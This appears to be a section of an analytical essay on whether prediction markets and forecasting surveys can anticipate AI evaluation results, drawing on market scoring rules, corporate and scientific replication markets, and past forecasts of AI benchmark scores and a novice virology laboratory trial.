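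The number of traders doesn't appear in that expression. Suppose a second trader thinks the first pushed the price too high and sells until it is back at 60 cents. If the model passes, he loses $28.77 and the sponsor pays out only about $18 overall. If it fails, he gains $69.31, which comes out of the first trader's $91.63, and the sponsor keeps the remaining $22. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's winnings or collects his losses, so the sponsor pays only for the overall change from the first price to the last. The same rule works as a market when there are several traders and as a reward for stating an honest probability when there is only one.

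The rule removes both of the order book's problems. A trader doesn't need another trader to be present, and she doesn't have to wonder what the other side knows, because the other side is a formula. Hanson's own projects show that such a system can work with few traders, but not how accurate it will be. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2013. It had about 300 users a month for about 100 questions at a time.

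### Buying a day of an expert's time

An expected profit of $19.27 won't persuade a virologist to spend a day reading test protocols, but both her expected profit and the sponsor's maximum loss scale with *b*. Suppose a day of her time is worth $1,000, and a day's work would typically move her estimate from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The sponsor then needs a *b* of about $5,200 and can lose at most about $3,600, which is small compared with the cost of a laboratory study with human participants.

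The virologist may still decline. To earn her expected $1,000, she has to put up about $4,765, and even if her 80% estimate is exactly right, she has a one-in-five chance of losing all of it. A salaried scientist might reasonably want much more than $1,000 to take that risk, or prefer a consulting fee. The sponsor could lend her the stake, but would then bear some of her losses.

The subsidy also goes mostly to whoever trades first. Once the price is at 80 cents, a second expert who has good reason to believe 90% can expect to make only about $190, which is not enough to pay for another day's work. If the sponsor opens the contract at 50 cents when a published trend already points to 75%, the early profit goes to someone who can simply trade on that trend without doing any new research. Setting the opening price carefully saves money for information that the sponsor doesn't already have.

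Unlikely dangers cost more to investigate. Suppose the contract opens at 10 cents and a day's work would show that the true chance is 20%. A doubling of the risk matters to a safety team, but at *b* = $100 the trader's expected profit from finding it is only $4.44. Raising that to $1,000 requires a *b* of about $22,500. The sponsor would then lose about $52,000 if the price rose to $1 and the model passed. That would be rare, and by Hanson's formula a sponsor who thinks 10% is right should expect to lose no more than about $7,300 on average, but the budget has to cover the $52,000 loss.

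A sponsor could reasonably start by spending a few thousand dollars per question on an evaluation result near even odds, and several times that on a long shot. The money mainly buys a chance to pay an expert without knowing beforehand who she is.

### How much money AI contracts attract

Some contracts on AI need no subsidy. By Struct's count, 12,396 traders traded about $6 million on whether Google would have the top model on Arena at the end of 2025. A later Struct listing shows $1.89 million traded on a similar contract, on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. These totals overstate the amount of forecasting because they include trades made when the answer was almost certain. The latest trades Struct lists on the Google contract were at 99.9 cents.

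Technology contracts make up a small share of trading on these exchanges. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted $260 million in purchases of technology contracts on Polymarket up to March 2026, or 1.1% of the total. That averages about $60,000 for each of the 4,308 contracts. On Kalshi, the median contract in the study by Bürgi and colleagues had $8,982 staked on it, even after they excluded contracts below $1,000.

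Contracts on a single score resemble a dangerous-capability contract more closely than the race for first place does. Their fortunes vary. One on whether any Gemini 3 model would reach a given Arena score by the end of 2025 drew 821 traders and $485,000, Struct's figures show. Another, on the first score of the next Gemini model, had 26 traders and $476 when Struct recorded it. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena Leaderboard debut*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket, gives prices for seven contracts in that family on 19 May 2026:

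| First score of at least | Price of "yes" | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| 1460 | 93 cents | $596 |
| 1470 | 73 cents | $653 |
| 1480 | 61 cents | $420 |
| 1490 | 19 cents | $398 |
| 1500 | 6 cents | $65 |
| 1510 | 3 cents | $80 |
| 1520 | 5 cents | $667 |

The last two prices are inconsistent. A model that reaches 1520 has also reached 1510, so the 1520 contract can't be worth more than the 1510 contract. In principle, a trader could buy the 1510 contract, sell the 1520 contract and make 2 cents a pair without risk. But the gap between the buying and selling prices on the 1510 contract alone was 1.7 cents, and only $512 was on offer, so the profit from correcting the error was roughly a few dollars. The contracts had probably just opened, since all trading in the 1510 contract had taken place within the previous day, and the prices may have improved later.

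A market scoring rule can prevent this error. If the sponsor runs a single rule over the eight score ranges that the seven cut-offs create, every price comes from the same set of probabilities and no two can conflict. With equal starting odds, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* ln 8, or $208 when *b* is $100. A single rule would also work better than three separate order books for a ladder of contracts at 8, 12 and 16 tasks, like the one suggested for Harbor's test.

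### Markets inside three companies

The best evidence on small markets comes from firms that ran them for their own staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) uses trading records from Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate, called Firm X in the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015).

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
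| Typical questions | Will a product launch on time? How many users will it have? | Weekly sales of a model; will a focus group like a feature? | Commodity prices, economic statistics, elections |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades per question | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Mechanism | Order book | Market scoring rule | Market scoring rule |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
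| Squared error compared with experts | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower | 8% to 9% lower |

Firm X is the most encouraging case for AI evaluations. Its 57 hand-picked traders, employees who traded only for reputation, made nine trades per question, yet their prices showed almost no detectable bias. However, they had nearly five years of practice and got regular feedback, because most of their questions concerned figures published monthly. By contrast, a dangerous-capability evaluation happens once or twice per model and may change between versions.

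The Google market's win over the experts is statistically firmer than the Ford market's, but it was easier to achieve. Ford has professional forecasters and uses their sales forecasts to decide how many parts to order. The market beat them, but over only 78 forecasts, and a gap that size would turn up about one time in ten if the two were equally good. At Google, the "expert" was a product manager whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, which takes less effort than a formal forecast.

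Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company. In markets on whether projects would finish on time, the price of the good outcome was roughly 24 percentage points too high, other things equal. The traders showed no such bias about news from outside Google and were, if anything, slightly pessimistic. Members of the project team and their friends were more likely than others to bet on success, perhaps to impress their managers or because they expected success. Mood played some part, since a 2% rise in Google's share price went with a rise of 3 to 4 points in the price of good outcomes, which faded within days.

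The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. More experienced traders, and those who had made money before, tended to bet against it, while people who lost money were more likely to stop trading. This is how a market should improve, but it took Google more than two years and hundreds of questions. An AI developer's staff might also be biased about evaluations, in a direction that isn't obvious. They may be proud of what the model can do and expect high scores, or want to release it and expect a reassuring result.

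Ford's market on new car features shows that a subsidised market can perform badly at first. Every contract opened at 50 cents, and early prices stayed too close to that level. Features with lukewarm support among employees traded well above zero, yet never reached the required level of interest in the focus groups. The opening price doesn't fully explain the bias, which persisted after dozens of trades and didn't appear at Firm X, which used the same software. The traders seem to have misjudged what customers wanted. Nobody knows whether they would have learned, because after two weeks Ford changed the contracts to pay out on the market's own final price. Traders then had to guess what other traders would think, and prices were no longer tied to the focus-group results.

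Managers didn't always welcome accurate markets either. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. Google decided against markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, because trading could have created inside information. Markets on a frontier model's evaluation results would raise the same worry at a listed AI company.

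### Long shots and long waits

A subsidy gives traders someone to trade with and a reason to participate. It does much less to correct two distortions that appear even on busy exchanges. Both affect low prices, and markets on severe dangers will often have low prices.

On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, a contract priced at 5 cents pays out only about 2% of the time. Unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones slightly too little, a pattern gamblers call the favourite–longshot bias. More trading doesn't get rid of it, since Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all of them. They reproduced it in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances.

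Polymarket's record is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, although the margin of error includes zero. The loss was 6% when they counted each contract equally, but long shots gained 4% when they grouped related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted each group equally. The result for technology contracts also depended on the method. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares the two exchanges, warns that pooling different topics can hide large differences in calibration. A health ministry that sees a price of 5 cents therefore shouldn't automatically adjust it to 2, because it has no good estimate yet of the bias in contracts on dangerous capabilities, and a wrong correction could lead it to ignore a real risk.

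The market scoring rule pays people little to correct such a price. With *b* at $100, a trader who knows that a 5-cent contract is worth 2 cents must put up $91.63 to win $3.11, and can expect to make $1.21. If *b* were $5,200, enough to pay for a day's work when the price is near even odds, she could still expect only about $63. A contract could therefore stay at 5 cents for months even if several people knew it was worth less.

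A distant settlement date reduces trading further. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract she believes is worth 60. This is an excellent deal if the contract settles tomorrow, but if it settles in five years, she could earn more from a bond that pays 4% a year, at far less risk. So she doesn't trade, and the price doesn't reflect what she knows.

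This empties the market and also pushes prices towards 50%. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) showed this effect on prices with a model and then with records from 1,787 markets. Betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Suppose traders want $1.10 back at settlement for each dollar they commit now. At a price of 10 cents, a trader will buy "yes" if she thinks the chance is above 11%, but will buy "no" at 90 cents only if she thinks it is below 1%. Traders who believe the chance is 2%, 5% or 8% think the price is too high but don't bet against it, so there is little selling to lower it.

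A larger subsidy doesn't help here. A trader who is sure the chance is 3% will buy "no" shares from the automated trader only until the "yes" price falls to about 12 cents, because below that price they return less than the 10% she wants. Raising *b* lets her buy more shares before the price reaches 12 cents, but she still stops there.

Paying interest on the money at stake helps. Kalshi introduced this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for anyone to measure the effect on contracts that last for years. Maresca simulated markets with AI programs as traders, comparing contracts that settled in four days with ones that settled in two years. Interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait, and the share of wealth that the programs put into the market rose from 17% to 62%. But the loss without interest was only 0.72 percentage points of bias. Maresca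 puts Page and Clemen's estimate from real trading at 4.7 to 10.9 points, so the simulation may have left out much of what causes bias among human traders.

If trading in the draft contract opened now and the contract settled at the end of September 2027, paying 4% annual interest on the virologist's $4,765 would cost the sponsor only about $160. She might still stay away if she would otherwise put the money in the stock market and expected to earn more there.

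## What replication markets showed

For more than a decade, small groups of scientists have traded in markets on whether published findings in their own fields will hold up when researchers repeat the studies with new participants. Each scientist gets $50 or $100 to bet against an automated trader. These replication markets are the closest tested precedent for a market on AI evaluations, because in both cases a few dozen specialists forecast the result of a slow, expensive test with a pass mark set in advance.

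The idea goes back to Robin Hanson's 1995 paper *Could Gambling Save Science?* He thought that researchers would reach a more honest consensus on a controversy if they could bet on how it would turn out. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields* (2020) recounts that he also saw markets as a way for funders to reward work on a question without committing money to a particular research group. For a long time hardly anyone tried it. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reports that the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues read Hanson's paper and in 2012 approached Brian Nosek, who was organising a large effort to repeat psychology studies. He agreed to add markets to it.

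### Betting on 103 findings

In these projects, a contract typically paid out if the finding replicated, meaning that the repeat study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By convention, an effect is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if there were really no effect.

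Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate, and reported the results in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. The markets ran in two batches, with 47 traders in the first and 45 in the second. Traders ranged from graduate students to professors, and each got $100 to trade with. A typical contract attracted 27 traders and 57 trades. Of the 41 replications finished when the paper came out, 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets correctly predicted 29 of the 41 results (71%). The average answer in a survey the traders filled in before trading correctly predicted 23 of 40 (58%). Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic lowered the survey's accuracy to 50%.

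Prediction markets did less well in economics. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, gave 97 traders $50 each to bet on whether 18 experiments would replicate. Every final price was between 59% and 94%, so the market in effect forecast that all 18 would. Eleven did, which made the market 61% accurate, the same score as answering "yes" every time. The survey made the same 18 forecasts but ranked the studies somewhat better, with a correlation between forecast and outcome of 0.52, compared with 0.30 for the market.

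The market was most accurate in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018), which covered 21 experiments. The researchers also ran the replications more carefully. If a first attempt failed, they recruited more participants until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell and colleagues, 2019) covered another 24 psychology findings, which many laboratories replicated together under a stricter criterion for success. The market predicted 75% of those outcomes correctly.

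*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these four projects, leaving out a few studies with missing data. A newer project has added 28 classic findings on social psychology and decision making, which students at the University of Hong Kong helped repeat. To forecast the results, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues recruited 64 traders for a first round and 50 for a second, again with $50 each (*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, 2026).

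| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| These four together | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |
| Hong Kong replications | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% |

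Prices clearly contained information, but they were too high in every project, by 14 percentage points on average in the pooled data. Scientists trusted their colleagues' published findings more than they should have. Some of the gap may come from the replications, since a repeat study with too few participants can miss a real effect. Better replications don't always come with better forecasts, however. The *Nature* and *Science* project had both, but the Hong Kong market did worse than most, even though the team told its traders that each replication would have at least a 95% chance of detecting the original effect.

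Because traders were optimistic and rarely doubted a finding, the market's forecasts of failure were much more reliable than its forecasts of success. Its forecasts of failure were right 28 times out of 31, compared with only 47 out of 72 for its forecasts of success.

Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the markets' eventual improvement in accuracy came within the first hour of trading and 90% within a week, and that later trades mostly added noise. A market on an AI test could probably open only a week or so before the testers get access to the model without losing much accuracy.

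Forsell and colleagues also ran markets on how large each replicated effect would be relative to the original. These markets attracted little trading and didn't work well, and the survey did better. This is a reason to doubt that a market could forecast a test score as a number, and to prefer yes-or-no contracts on whether the score will pass a few chosen cut-offs.

### Three thousand claims, few answers

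Repeating a study can cost far more than forecasting the result, so researchers could forecast the results of thousands of studies and repeat only some. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the cancelled Policy Analysis Market, began a programme called SCORE to do this for the social sciences. The New York Times (2026) says the hope was to create a kind of credit score for science, which officials could use to decide what findings to base a policy on.

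One of the SCORE teams, Replication Markets, set out to forecast whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. According to *Replication Markets* (2020), the programme planned to check only about 250 of the claims, roughly 100 by direct replication and 150 by testing the claim on other data. The team's recruitment notice, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), published on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, offered play money for trading and a little over $100,000 in real payouts to the most accurate of an expected 500 forecasters. That is about $33 per claim, whereas the psychology markets of 2012 and 2014 handed out about $210 in stakes per study.

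The financial incentive was also weaker because most bets would never settle. If a claim has a one-in-twelve chance of being checked, and bets on unchecked claims pay nothing, the average reward for being right falls to a twelfth of what it would be if every claim were checked. The team partly addressed this by paying for survey responses based on how they compared with other people's responses instead of with the outcome. This gives people a reason to answer even when no replication takes place, but it can't show whether the crowd as a whole is wrong.

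The results came out in April 2026. SCORE tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% replicated by the usual criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts from Replication Markets with those from repliCATS, a rival team whose forecasters discussed each claim in small groups before giving their estimates. The markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, either method had about a 76% chance of giving the higher estimate to the one that replicated.

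The earlier markets had averaged 73% accuracy, so accuracy seems to have held up as the number of claims grew from dozens to thousands. But the comparison used only 37 high-quality replications, just over 1% of the papers. With so few studies, the difference between 73% and 68% is about two studies, and the markets' true accuracy could easily be 60% or 85%. The New York Times reports a similar figure for SCORE's experts, who were right about three-quarters of the time over 132 replications.

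SCORE also paid for three automated systems, including a market whose traders were all bots. None was consistently good at predicting which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science then ran a contest for outside teams. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that nearly all of the models in the second round did. Automated systems seem to be catching up quickly, at least on this task.

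### A survey, or one line of arithmetic

The case for running a market that forecasts correctly 73% of the time depends on how accurate the sponsor's less expensive alternatives would have been.

A survey requires little more than the time people take to fill it in. The market correctly predicted whether 75 of the 103 pooled findings would replicate, and the survey did so for 68. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. With the Hong Kong project included, where they tied, the totals are 93 and 86 out of 131.

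Counting right and wrong calls, though, treats a forecast of 51% like one of 95%, so Gordon and colleagues also measured the average distance between forecast and outcome. It was 0.384 for the market and 0.423 for the survey, a small but statistically significant difference. Most of the difference appears to come from market prices being more extreme. Averaging many people's answers pulls the result towards the middle, while a confident trader can move a price a long way. In the first psychology project, survey averages ranged from 32% to 74% and market prices from 13% to 88%.

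A survey can produce more extreme forecasts without any trading if researchers count the share of respondents who think success is more likely than not, instead of averaging their probabilities. If 20 people say 60% and five say 30%, the average is 54% but the share is 80%. With this method, the survey's average error in the pooled data fell to 0.39, almost the same as the market's.

In each of these projects, the survey respondents knew that they could trade afterwards. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that this may have improved their answers, and suggest randomising whether the survey or the market comes first. They also doubt, reasonably, whether the market's small advantage is worth the extra cost.

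The original study's p-value is an even easier forecast to obtain, since it is already in the paper. A simple rule predicts that a finding will replicate if its p-value is at most 0.005 and fail otherwise. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), from the statistics blog Replication Index, applied this rule to the same 103 findings and got 74 right, one fewer than the market. The blog has its own rival index to promote, which did slightly worse than the rule. In the economics project, original p-values and sample sizes both tracked the outcomes better than market prices did, and only one of the eight studies with a p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate.

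| | Market | p-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 75 of 103 | 74 of 103 |
| Right when forecasting failure | 28 of 31 | 39 of 54 |
| Right when forecasting success | 47 of 72 | 35 of 49 |

The market and the rule have nearly identical totals but different strengths. A funder who wanted a short list of findings to distrust would do better with the market. The rule produces a longer list that includes more of the bad findings but also more good ones.

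Replication Index also found that price and p-value each added predictive information that the other lacked. Traders evidently knew things that the p-value doesn't capture, perhaps that a result was implausible or a method shaky. But the prices didn't fully reflect the p-value, as efficient prices would have, even though traders could look it up and the economics organisers had shown it to them. Traders also missed other public evidence. In Many Labs 2, they set a price of 72% on the claim that asking people about their marriage first changes how they then rate their lives, and the replication failed. A 2005 review of earlier studies had already shown that the effect was much smaller than the original paper reported.

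For AI evaluations, the obvious counterpart of the p-value rule is the previous model's score on the same test plus the usual gain between models. A developer can calculate this in a minute. If a market's price mostly matches that estimate, the sponsor learns very little from the market, but still has to arrange a legal review, keep a list of people who may not trade, and deal with an ongoing incentive to leak information. A survey has far fewer of these problems. The replication record suggests starting with a survey and the simple estimate, and adding a market only where it has predicted results more accurately than both.

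### What carries over to AI tests

The practical findings apply best to AI evaluations. A few dozen specialists, given modest sums and an automated trader, will trade on technical questions and produce informative prices within days. The 73% accuracy rate is much harder to apply, one reason being that about half of all published findings replicate.

Rare events change what a forecast is worth. In the pooled data, the market forecast failure for 28 of the 53 findings that failed and for only 3 of the 50 that replicated. Suppose a market could spot dangerous AI models equally well, giving a warning for 53% of those that will cross a threshold and for 6% of those that won't. Suppose also that only one test in twenty shows a crossing. Then, in 1,000 tests:

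Crossings with a warning: 50 × 0.53 ≈ 26

False alarms: 950 × 0.06 = 57

Crossings without a warning: 50 − 26 = 24

Only about 32% of the warnings would be right, compared with 90% of the failure forecasts in the replication markets, even though the forecasters are equally perceptive. The warnings would still help decide which models get a slow laboratory study, because less than 3% of the models without one would cross the threshold. But the lack of a warning wouldn't mean a model is safe, because nearly half the models that cross the threshold would not have had one.

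Replication traders leaned towards "yes", which made their "no" forecasts more trustworthy. Traders on AI evaluations may instead lean towards "no" after watching many models stay below a threshold, which would make a low price the weaker signal. That bias would be more dangerous for a safety team, because a low price could falsely reassure it. Contracts on ordinary test scores avoid much of this problem because their writers can set the cut-off where the odds are close to even.

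Another lesson comes from a calculation that Dreber and colleagues ran on their prices. The contracts paid on the outcome of a replication, but what scientists want to know is whether the hypothesis is true, and a true hypothesis can fail its test. Let *m* be the market price, *d* the chance that the test detects a real effect, and *f* the chance that it reports an effect that isn't there. The probability that the effect is real is then:

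p = (m − f) ÷ (d − f)

Working backwards, they estimated that the typical hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the original study, 56% after it, and 98% after a successful replication or 6% after a failed one. The same formula applies to a test for a dangerous ability. If testers have so little time that they detect the ability in only 60% of the models that have it, and they raise a false alarm 5% of the time, a price of 30 cents implies a 45% chance that the model has the ability. The replicators could estimate *d* because standard formulas give the chance of detecting an effect of a given size in a sample of a given size, but AI testers have no such formula for elicitation.

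Information was also spread more evenly in the replication markets than it would be in markets on AI evaluations. Nobody knew most of the results when trading closed. In the psychology project, 14 traders who were helping to run replications could not bet on their own studies. Replicators already knew eight results when the first batch closed, but they had agreed not to share them. An AI developer's staff may have months of internal results on a model before an outside tester sees it. If the staff can't trade, the remaining traders will know much less than the psychologists, who could read the original paper and the full replication plan. Publishing the test protocol and the last model's results would close part of that gap.

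The economics project also kept market prices from influencing the replications. Only three members of the team could see the prices before the replications were finished, and none of the three collected data. In a public market on an AI test, the testers could see the price and might try harder to draw out an ability that traders expect them to find.

An AI model may get new training, tools or refusals between the opening of a contract and the test, whereas a psychology experiment published in 2008 stays the same while people bet on it. Even in the replication markets, replicators switched to a different experiment in two of the 44 psychology studies after forecasting had begun. When a replication wasn't finished in time, the organisers paid traders at the market price, which rewards them for guessing what other traders think, as Ford's revised contracts did. Such problems were occasional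 in the replication markets but would be common with AI models.

The replication markets' greatest advantage may be that they all concerned the same question, whether a replication would find a significant effect in the same direction. That question means much the same thing for all 103 findings, so researchers could pool the results and find that prices were 14 points too high. A dozen AI evaluations in different formats would give them much less evidence. Camerer and colleagues simulated their 18-study economics project 10,000 times, assuming that every price was exactly the right probability, and only about 15% of the simulations showed a statistically significant link between prices and outcomes. Even if a market on a handful of AI tests were excellent, it could take years to gather enough results to prove it.

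Dreber and colleagues recommend random selection for studies that are expensive to repeat, and it could also help with expensive AI evaluations. A sponsor would open contracts on, say, 60 combinations of model and test, close trading, then draw ten at random and pay for those evaluations. Traders would have to take all 60 seriously, and the ten results would be a fair sample of how good the forecasts were. The sponsor could instead use the prices to choose which evaluations to run, as *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* did for replications. That directs money to the most interesting cases, but the sample is no longer representative, so the results are weaker evidence about the forecasts that nobody checked.

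Traders in the replication markets bet $50 or $100 supplied by the organisers, so they couldn't lose their own money. Hardly anything outside academic careers depended on the results, and the economics project kept the original authors out of its markets. An AI evaluation can delay a release or a training run, and a trader with a commercial interest in the result might spend far more than $100 on it. Some of that spending could improve the forecasts, since $50 doesn't buy much of an expert's time, but some could go into influencing the price or the test result, which few people had a reason to do for an old psychology experiment.

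## How well people have forecast AI evaluations

The direct evidence on how well people forecast AI evaluations comes from surveys and panels, in which people stated a score, a date or a probability but did not trade. The Forecasting Research Institute ran several of these, usually recruiting both subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in past forecasting tournaments. Two results from 2025, both about AI and virology, surprised most of its forecasters in opposite directions.

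### A written test and a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asking when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

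Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but only a further study showed that a model had already reached the level of skill they were asked about. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers ran this study because respondents had linked that level of skill to a much higher risk of an epidemic. Some of the forecasting error therefore probably came from underestimating what models could already do. Forecasters who underestimate today's models will also set their forecasts for next year's too low, even if they have a good sense of how fast models improve.

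In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and materials but no instructor. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

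For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 (including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% |
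| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Bad luck can't explain the miss on the AI group. If each novice with AI had a 27% chance of finishing, the chance of four or fewer of the 77 finishing would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 300. The forecast for the internet group is more consistent with the result, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

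It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI helps. Their medians implied that AI would roughly double the success rate. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a doubling, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.24 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the study after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI would have looked useless in a contract on completing all three tasks, but mildly helpful in one on the number of steps completed.

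The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they expected far too many novices to succeed. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is to learn. But their median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate. Superforecasters more accurately predicted that most novices would fail, but expected AI to double the success rate. These are ratios of group medians, so they only roughly indicate what individuals believed. The groups were also small. Superforecasters still had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in just over three-quarters of random resamples of the forecasters, but the differences were not statistically significant.

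Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. That forecast may be right, but it implies little progress. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

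### Years of low forecasts for test scores

The virology test fits a pattern that goes back at least to 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while forecasters on Hypermind, another platform, underestimated scores the most.

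A larger exercise followed in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, with rewards for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
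|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

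Superforecasters did worse than the experts on these AI benchmarks but better on the Active Site trial. A tendency to expect little change would explain both results, since it helps when a trial finds no effect and hurts when scores double in a year. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so there is no general reason to prefer either one for AI evaluations.

### A better year

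Forecasts of 2025 scores were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey on the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted results for the end of that year.

| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
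| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. A RE-Bench score of 0 means the model did not improve the code it started with, and a score of 1 means it matched a human expert's result. SWE-bench Verified is a rare case in which forecasters overestimated the score. Several had reasoned that companies train hard for that test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start rising.

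OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open, which made some of these forecasts easier. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. On FrontierMath, those who answered after it could start from a score of 24%, which left a rise of 17 percentage points to predict instead of 39.

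The respondents were also an unusual group, recruited by AI Digest mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast AI scores at least as well as the others, which suggests that the group didn't do well simply because it expected fast progress.

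Two of the results were uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks another model might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which would have changed who got paid on a contract with a 70% cut-off.

### Expecting companies to stay quiet

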